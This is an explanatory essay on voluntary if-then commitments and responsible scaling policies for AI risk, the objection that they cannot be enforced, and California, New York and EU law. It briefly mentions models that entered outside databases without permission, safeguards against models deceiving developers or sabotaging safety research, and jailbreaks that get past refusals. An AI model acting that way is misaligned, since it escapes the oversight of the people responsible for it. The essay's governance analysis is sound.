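# The enforcement objection to voluntary if-then commitments for AI risk

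## What an if-then commitment is and what Karnofsky proposed

An if-then commitment is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to have specific protective measures, called safeguards, in place if a model has a specific dangerous capability, called the tripwire capability. The developer also promises to delay the model's release or further development until the safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky set out the general idea in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and credited the term to earlier work by others. AI companies had begun to publish promises of this kind a year earlier, in documents generally called safety frameworks, with names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework".

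Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and formerly led its grantmaking. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, and has worked there full time since January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that his job was to work on the company's responsible scaling policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reported that he led the policy's 2026 rewrite. He wrote the Carnegie paper after the marriage but before taking the job, so he was not a disinterested observer of the companies he was advising.

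An if-then commitment lets people who disagree about how soon a dangerous capability will appear agree on what should follow if it does. Someone who expects the capability within a year or two can support the commitment because it should soon bring strong safeguards. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away, or will never come, can support it too, because if they are right, the company pays for little beyond testing.

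METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made an earlier version of this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), addressing both people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it is too early to worry. METR added the condition that such tests must be accurate enough, because missing a real danger would be unfair to the first group and repeated false alarms would be unfair to the second.

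The bargain cannot satisfy everyone. Karnofsky concedes that no test will fully rule out a tripwire capability, so people who think the risks are huge and imminent may find any such scheme too lax. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of a technology before it exists.

### The worked example

Much of the Carnegie paper works through a single example of a commitment, explaining the risk and then the remedy. Karnofsky wrote the example himself to avoid the commercial and legal considerations that shape a company's own policy. The risk is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to. A model that supplied the expertise to anyone who asked would greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack.

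The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He pictures someone without deep expertise in the field who probably has a college education and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. This is more exact than the wording companies were using. Anthropic's threshold at the time was a model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", which leaves much to the judgement of whoever designs the test.

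If a model has the tripwire capability, the developer must meet two requirements:

- It may deploy the model only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get such advice from it.
- It may store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is, only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

Neither safeguard is much use alone. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even a model that no one could jailbreak would be unsafe if its weights were stolen, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Open models have the same problem, since their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Karnofsky saw a case for forbidding the open release of a model with this capability, but he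 left the question undecided because open models also have large benefits.

A developer that cannot meet the requirements should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. The ban on storage is more demanding, because a company with weak security would break its promise by finishing the training run and keeping the result. Karnofsky therefore expects the commitment to mean pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near. METR had drawn the same distinction in 2023, saying that a company unable to prevent misuse would have to withhold the model from users, including its own staff, while one unable to prevent theft would have to stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

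The weapons adviser is one of six tripwire capabilities that Karnofsky (2024) proposed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. The six also cover state weapons programmes, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Another of his criteria, that the safeguards should be hard to put in place, matters more for the enforcement question. If a quick and cheap measure would remove a risk, a company can adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without an elaborate promise. If-then commitments are for cases where keeping the promise is expensive or takes years of preparation.

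### How tests stand in for the tripwire

Nobody can directly check whether a model has reached the weapons tripwire. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment that would give novices basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. This would be impractical because the participants might release a real weapon. Developers instead rely on evaluations, which are tests that provide indirect evidence of the capability.

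The closest substitutes are also the most expensive. Researchers could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty. They could also have a human expert play a future model over chat, to learn where novices get stuck and when advice helps most, and then turn the transcripts into automated tests. The most common evaluations in 2024 were far simpler, and many mainly tested whether a model could answer questions about chemistry and biology.

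Answering questions is much easier than guiding an amateur through a long practical project, so a model that does badly on simple question-and-answer tests is probably far from the tripwire. Good results don't show whether a model is close to it. For models that do well, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out, and he thinks it should then act as though the capability may well be there.

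Tests can understate a model's abilities if the testers prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and overstate them if the model memorised similar problems during training.

For these reasons, and because models grow in large steps between tests, the commitment should take effect early, when evaluations suggest that the tripwire is near. The gap between this early alarm and the tripwire is the buffer. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, the company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and aim for a sixfold buffer. Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the alarm. The next test comes at four times the compute, and the tripwire lies at about six times, so the company should learn of the problem with some room to spare. This assumes that dangerous capabilities grow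 fairly smoothly with compute, which nobody can guarantee.

With a buffer, some models will get heavy safeguards that they may not need, and companies have since accepted this in practice. In September 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the weapons tripwire. But in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), multiple developers released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Uncertainty was enough to trigger the "then" part of the commitment, as it is meant to be when there is a buffer.

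### Where the idea came from and how far it has spread

The idea began as the responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to define such policies and argue for them publicly. METR credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's general proposal. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. It removed that commitment in February 2026.

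METR thought a good policy should cover five things: the limits beyond which scaling is unsafe, the protections needed, the evaluations, the response if protections lag behind, and accountability. The if-then formula covers the first four but not accountability, meaning how outsiders could tell whether a company is doing what it promised. Karnofsky treats that as a separate question.

OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. The three documents differed in how firmly they tied the "if" to the "then":

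| Company | The "if" | The "then" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials | Each level has its own security and deployment measures, with a pause if the company cannot meet them |
| OpenAI | Ratings from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk | No deployment if a model still rates "high" after safeguards; no further development if it still rates "critical" |
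| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | A menu of measures, from which the company would choose case by case |

ASL-3 is the level in Anthropic's scheme closest to Karnofsky's example. It called for strong measures against misuse and security that would probably stop thieves other than states. Google DeepMind's framework was the loosest of the three because it let the company wait until after a capability had appeared to decide which safeguards it required. The company said it intended to fix this in a later version.

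Governments then helped make the practice an industry norm. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They could also change their approach later if they gave public reasons, according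 to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

By December 2025 four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments and twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and call if-then commitments a key part of these documents. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had made the full promise by including all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

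### The benefits Karnofsky claims

Karnofsky first claims that voluntary commitments can serve as a prototype for regulation. In 2024 nobody knew which tests were informative, how often to run them or how to judge whether a safeguard was good enough. Companies that tried to keep such commitments would learn these things, and could revise their methods faster than a legislature can revise a statute. METR had said in 2023 that regulators would gain people to hire as well as practices to copy. Neither Karnofsky nor METR thought that the law should simply adopt what companies had chosen.

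The commitments should also give a company a roadmap. If it expects its models to reach a tripwire in two years, it knows what its security and misuse teams must have ready by then and can staff them accordingly. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time, which is some evidence that this happened, though it comes from the company itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, Karnofsky put this kind of preparation first among the original goals of RSPs. He called it a forcing function and wrote that it never required ironclad commitments, only that a company would find it embarrassing to fall short. If he is right, a commitment that nobody can enforce may still get a company to prepare in the years before a tripwire, even if the company breaks it once the tripwire is reached.

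The last claimed benefit is a "race to the top". If companies can develop and deploy powerful models only with strong safeguards, then being good at safeguards becomes a commercial advantage, and companies will put money and talent into them. This works only if every serious competitor is held to the same condition. A rival that has made no commitment, or breaks the one it made, can skip the safeguards and release its model sooner. Karnofsky recognized this problem and suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for that situation.

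## The objection that voluntary commitments cannot be enforced

The rival that has made no commitment is one part of a wider argument against voluntary if-then commitments, the enforcement objection. Its conclusion is that such commitments will not hold under pressure, because nobody outside the company can check them or punish a breach. Critics stress different points, but between them they rely on five premises:

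1. A commitment matters only when keeping it is costly.
2. The company writes the commitment, interprets it and can revise it.
3. Outsiders cannot verify whether a model has reached the tripwire or whether the safeguards work.
4. A breach carries no penalty.
5. Nothing binds the company's rivals.

A simple condition shows how these fit together. A company that looks only to its own interests will keep a commitment when

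*expected legal penalty + expected loss of reputation and staff trust > gain from going ahead.*

"Expected" means the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that the company suffers it. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Gain from going ahead | Expected legal penalty | Expected loss of reputation and staff trust | Does the commitment hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
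| No law, uncommitted rivals, everyone learns of the breach | 2,000 | 0 | 500 | No |
| The same, with a 50 percent chance of a $4 billion fine | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | Yes |
| No law, but rivals keep the same commitment | 300 | 0 | 500 | Yes |
| The same, but only a 40 percent chance that anyone finds out | 300 | 0 | 200 | No |

In the first row, the company breaks its promise publicly because the scandal hurts it less than the delay would. It keeps the promise if the fine is large enough, or if its rivals keep the promise too, since customers then have nowhere else to go and the company loses little by waiting. But if the breach will probably stay secret, the company breaks its promise anyway.

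The table leaves out a company's power to revise its commitment. A company that rewrites its policy before going ahead has technically broken nothing, so it can expect its reputation to suffer less. The condition also leaves out leaders who would keep the promise at a loss because they fear the danger themselves. Such leaders may well exist, but the public cannot know whether a company has them, or will still have them when the commitment applies.

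### Promises that become expensive

Google's promise on weapons lasted only until it became inconvenient. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google said in 2018 it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against a US military project. In 2021 it took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a return to national security work. In early 2025 it removed the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

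Companies also sometimes break promises that are easy to keep. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Publishing a model card is much easier than delaying a model, so the case suggests that some commitments fail because companies neglect them, even before serious commercial pressure arises.

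The premise is still too strong. A commitment that acts as a forcing function, as Karnofsky described, also matters in the years when it is easy to keep. The preparations it prompts also make it easier to keep later, since a company whose safeguards are ready does not need to pause.

### Who interprets and revises the commitment

The final decision usually rests with the people who run the company. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework, which makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Under the May 2025 Anthropic policy they examined, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination". Most of the frameworks use hedged language about pausing, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

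Even a firm promise can leave a company wide discretion if its terms are vague. Siméon Campos, who criticised RSPs soon after they appeared and later co-wrote the study by Stelling and colleagues, pointed to the statement in Anthropic's first policy that a model at the ASL-3 level was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world by copying itself. He noted that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a company calls an event unlikely and it happens, nobody can tell whether the company judged badly or had bad luck.

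Some revisions have weakened companies' commitments, as critics feared. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks. Between its February 2025 draft and the final version in August, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards, changed "would" to "may" in several places, and removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds using the example of a model that doubled the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. In the next version, it replaced this with "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates.

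Some revision is necessary, because the first frameworks were experiments and everyone involved expected to find mistakes in them. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether changes by xAI and Google DeepMind were corrections or retreats, because the companies had not explained them. Anthropic did publish its reasons at length when it removed its pause commitment in February 2026, which let outsiders argue with the decision but gave them no power over it.

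A company can also set up internal bodies to restrain its executives. A committee of OpenAI's board can review management's safety decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches anonymously and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, on changes to its policy. These arrangements make it harder for a company to break a commitment unnoticed. They were still incomplete in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

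### What outsiders can check

Even if companies kept nothing secret, verification would face a scientific obstacle. The policy researcher Wasil (2023) objected in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* that responsible scaling policies relied on tests that did not yet exist, whereas the aviation and nuclear industries have long-established ways of measuring danger. An auditor cannot confirm that a model is below the tripwire if the company has only indirect evidence.

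Outsiders can look for evidence of compliance in what companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight pledges that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own published material showed it had done what the indicator described. The mean score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

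The 16 companies averaged 17 percent for protecting model weights, one of the two safeguards in Karnofsky's worked example. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. By contrast, all 16 reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to advertise anyway.

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence by the end of 2024. The study therefore measures what outsiders can check more than what companies did. Companies have good reason to say little about security, since details could help a thief, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The pledges were also not if-then commitments, because they did not tie safeguards to a tripwire. But the low score for security does support the premise about verification, because nobody could tell from public documents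 whether a company had excellent, undisclosed protection or hardly any.

Stelling and colleagues instead assessed what companies promise in their safety frameworks, scoring 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria were deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Companies could therefore have made up much of the shortfall by adopting provisions from one another's frameworks.

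The study covers only texts, so it cannot show how any company behaved. A company would score well for strong promises even if it ignored them, and badly for a thin document even if its practices were good. The scorers were also not neutral. Campos was already a critic of RSPs, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. However, the scorers published the reasoning and quotations behind each score, so readers can check their judgements.

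None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI's 2023 framework said that independent third parties would audit the company's evaluation results. The later version provided for outside checks on security and safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to audit the company's risk assessments or its adherence to the framework.

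The leading companies did slightly better in more recent grades, though these are not comparable with the earlier percentages because the graders used their own standards and fewer indicators. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including answers to a survey. For safety frameworks, the experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The other five got a D or worse. The institute concluded that companies were publishing fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority.

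Outsiders can sometimes assess a company's models directly. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI and Anthropic with agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, do this. But such access depends on the company's consent, and a company under pressure to break a commitment would have reason to refuse. The premise is more accurately stated as outsiders being able to verify only what the company allows them to.

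### What a breach costs

Shortly after the Seoul summit, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety stated the objection bluntly in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*. It called RSPs "voluntary and unenforceable" and wrote that companies could violate them without serious repercussions. It accepted that RSPs were useful as one layer of defence among several, but argued that the profit motive could erode safety practices even at well-intentioned companies.

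A reader who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries replied beneath the article that this was too simple. A company that abandons a public promise looks hypocritical to its staff, its regulators and the public. It may also be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product, and for misleading shareholders if its shares trade publicly. Once a large organisation has set up teams and procedures to carry out a policy, dismantling them also takes effort.

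Negligence law can also give companies a reason to adopt the safeguards others in their industry use, even if they never committed to them. Wildeford explains that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A safeguard that begins as a voluntary commitment can become common practice, and a company that skips it may then lose a lawsuit.

All these consequences are real, but they are weakest where if-then commitments need them most. A negligence claim normally requires that someone has already been harmed, whereas the commitment exists to prevent a catastrophe that no company could pay for. A standard based on common practice can also fall if companies weaken their safeguards together. A company can avoid liability for misleading statements by changing its stated policy before it changes what it does. As for staff trust, Google's employees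 won the 2018 promise by protesting, but the company later dismissed workers who protested against the Israeli contract.

Wildeford notes that backsliding can provoke public anger and government action if people are paying attention, but that the immediate repercussions are otherwise minimal. The Center for AI Safety's claim was therefore roughly right about legal penalties when it was written, but overstated about consequences in general. It also needs qualifying now that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

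### Rivals and the escape clause

Competition also affects how much a company gains by going ahead. Wasil imagines a company that needs two years to learn how to control its system and fears that a rival is two months behind. If it waits, it loses its lead and the dangerous system appears anyway. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies were careful, but each gains by cutting corners whatever the others do.

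The escape clause is an attempt to deal with this openly. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggested wording that would let a company stop keeping its commitments if someone who was not keeping them was close to building more capable models. He referred readers to METR for a fuller version, which is considerably stricter. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a company may continue only if:

- it believes that the risks from other developers' continued scaling are unacceptably high;
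- it has exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation;
- it keeps working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, including itself;
- it tells its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe.

Karnofsky's short version depends on who is ahead, while METR's depends on danger. METR's also discourages leaving by requiring the company to admit that it is creating an immediate risk of catastrophe. The company would have to tell governments and its staff, but METR did not list the general public.

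Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it was effectively killing commitments. He argued that the clause lets a company race ahead because it considers itself good and fears that worse companies will get there first, and that every company considers itself good. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would each say they must be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they must keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Campos also doubted that reporting to the government would deter anyone, since a government so inattentive that a private company has to come to the rescue is unlikely to do much when the company notifies it. Above all, he argued that a company has no business deciding to increase a catastrophic risk to everyone else.

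The case for the clause is that an unconditional promise might do worse. If careful developers stop and careless ones do not, the careless ones will end up with the most powerful models. METR argued that a company with the clause would still have to test for dangerous capabilities, and would want its safeguards ready to avoid ever having to make the admission. A company that would go ahead once a rival was about to overtake it also misleads people less by saying so than by promising to stop regardless. Karnofsky added that incomplete enforcement is a problem for almost any way of reducing AI risk. In 2024 he hoped that the clause would not soon matter, because a small number of developers interested in if-then commitments seemed likely to build the next generation of leading models.

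Campos makes the stronger argument about the loose version. Nearly every leading developer has a rival close behind it, so a clause that refers only to a competitor's position could apply almost all the time. METR's conditions address part of his complaint, but the company still decides for itself whether it has met them.

Companies have since adopted provisions that resemble the loose version more than METR's. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify deploying a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created the danger. Under such rules, one company's lower standards give others a reason to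 lower theirs. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had expressed support for a pause, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, joined at the same time and on verifiable terms.

### Insufficient or harmful

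Even with these qualifications, the five premises support the conclusion that voluntary commitments are not enough, which hardly anyone disputes. Karnofsky wrote in his Carnegie Endowment paper, "Voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low." He did not expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also expected dangerous capabilities to become cheaper over time, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them followed the same practices. In the long run, he wrote, the framework would need regulation and probably international coordination, with stricter rules than companies would choose for themselves.

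Some critics go further and argue that voluntary commitments do harm by reassuring policymakers and delaying effective laws. Campos thought the phrase "responsible scaling" already implied that scaling would continue. He expected companies to lobby for weak versions of the idea, and policymakers to struggle to tell these from strong ones, because the differences were in technical details and nobody had quantified the risk. He proposed the plainer name "voluntary safety commitments", with a notice that governments should not adopt them as public policy. The worry was common enough that, a month after publishing its proposal, METR revised it to make clear that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

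Paul Christiano, who had done much to design RSPs, disputed in 2023 that they would make regulation harder. He expected them to make it easier, and said he would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought otherwise. He agreed that voluntary policies were unlikely to be universal or to get adequate oversight but, like Karnofsky and METR, saw them as practice for regulation. He also thought they would give the public something definite to criticise and help establish that serious precautions can be necessary. Where he had seen companies and officials discuss RSPs, he thought the likely alternative was less action rather than a stricter law. He said he was no expert in policy and was relying partly on the impressions of people who knew more about it.

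Much of this disagreement is about time. Christiano's argument depends on several rounds of improvement, in which companies try something, critics find the faults and legislators act on what everyone has learned. Campos thought severe risks would arrive before this process finished, and he knew of no industry whose voluntary standards had improved substantially within a few years. One reply was that AI's growing economic importance would keep giving governments new opportunities to legislate.

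Later events partly support both sides. Legislators in the European Union and California have written safety frameworks into law, much as Christiano hoped. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the July 2026 index to suggest that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had put a durable alternative in place. This evidence does not settle whether the commitments delayed legislation, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without them.

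## How voluntary commitments could become binding, and how far the law has gone

Karnofsky's answer to the enforcement objection was a timeline. In his Carnegie Endowment paper he wrote that if-then commitments would probably succeed only if qualified outside auditors emerged and regulation came to back the commitments. He gave an example of how both might happen:

1. In the first one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society groups publish if-then commitments. Government AI safety institutes advise on where the tripwires should be. Companies that already have commitments carry them out and learn which procedures are practical.
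2. After one to two years, attention shifts to formal industry standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and to third parties who audit whether companies keep their commitments.
3. Perhaps two years on, once the practices are mature enough for formal standards, policymakers can write regulations based on the commitments that have proved workable.

In 2024, he thought it was probably too early for the law to prescribe particular commitments. The first ones were less than a year old, and he thought many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. In the meantime, legislators could question companies in hearings and letters, and give them incentives to write their own commitments.

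Campos had objected that severe risks might arrive before such a process finished, and Karnofsky conceded that they might. He wrote that if progress was fast enough to produce extremely dangerous capabilities within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be ready to contain them. By November 2026, risks once thought hypothetical had become documented concerns, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They cited models that had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without permission. These incidents were much smaller than the catastrophes Karnofsky had in mind, but they happened while auditing was still immature.

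The stages also came out of order. Companies published more frameworks roughly on Karnofsky's schedule, but California passed its law in September 2025, a year after his paper and before audits were normal practice. The state could act that early because its law let companies decide what to commit to, which is close to the light regulation Karnofsky had thought possible from the start.

### Three strengths of legal duty

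A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow the framework it has published, or to meet thresholds and safeguards set by the state. A duty to publish helps outsiders see what a company has promised but doesn't require the company to keep those promises. A duty to follow the framework adds a penalty for breaking them, though the company still decides what to promise. If the state sets the thresholds and safeguards, the company no longer makes that decision.

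| Law | Strength of the duty | In force | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, with thresholds largely left to the company | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

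SB 53 applies most fully to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines dangerous capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses third parties and protects unreleased model weights. The law doesn't specify what the framework must say on these topics, so a company could set a very high threshold and still comply.

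The Act also requires a company to provide a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, and the Act does not authorize anyone to stop a release.

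California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 called for annual independent audits and for fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the first fine could have reached $50 million.

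New York followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act "closely tracks" SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Unlike California, New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department may later be able to fill in details that the legislature left open.

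The EU AI Act comes closer to standards set by the state. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and keep the models secure, whatever the developers' own policies contain. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, define the levels of risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within those levels. The company still chooses most of the thresholds, but the European Commission can judge whether it has met its duties under the Act. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

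### What the fines change

A fine of $1 million adds little to a company's incentive to keep a commitment. In the earlier invented example, a company gained $2 billion by breaking its promise and lost $500 million in reputation and staff trust. Even if the fine were certain, the expected loss would rise only to $501 million. California would have to prove more than 1,500 violations, each with the maximum fine, for the loss to exceed the gain. For any company large enough to face the fine, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

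SB 53 could do more by making secret breaches easier to discover. In the example where rivals kept the same commitment, the company broke its own because it stood to gain $300 million, while its expected loss, with a 40 percent chance of discovery, was only $200 million. If the chance of discovery rose to 70 percent, the expected loss would be $350 million and the company would keep its commitment even without a fine. The Act's whistleblower protections could raise the chance of discovery. They cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report violations to the Attorney General, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

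European fines are large enough to deter some breaches directly. A company with a turnover of 20 billion could face a fine of 600 million (ignoring the difference between euros and dollars). With a 40 percent chance of discovery, that adds 240 million to the expected loss of 200 million. The total of 440 million outweighs a gain of 300 million, but not a gain of 2 billion. For a breach that profitable, the power to withdraw a model is a stronger deterrent because it can take away the gain.

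### Who decides what a framework means

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a dispute arose over how to read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

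Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's answer. The company said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

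OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

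The allegation alone does not establish a violation, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. If OpenAI's framework were only a voluntary promise, the company's own reading of it would have been final. Because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, a court can now overrule that reading, but only if the Attorney General decides to sue.

### The power to rewrite

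Under SB 53, a company can change its framework rather than argue about it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval, and the law sets no minimum standard for the text. Suppose a company finds in testing that a new model has crossed a threshold, and the safeguards it promised are a year away. It could raise the threshold, publish its reasons and release the model, probably without breaking the law.

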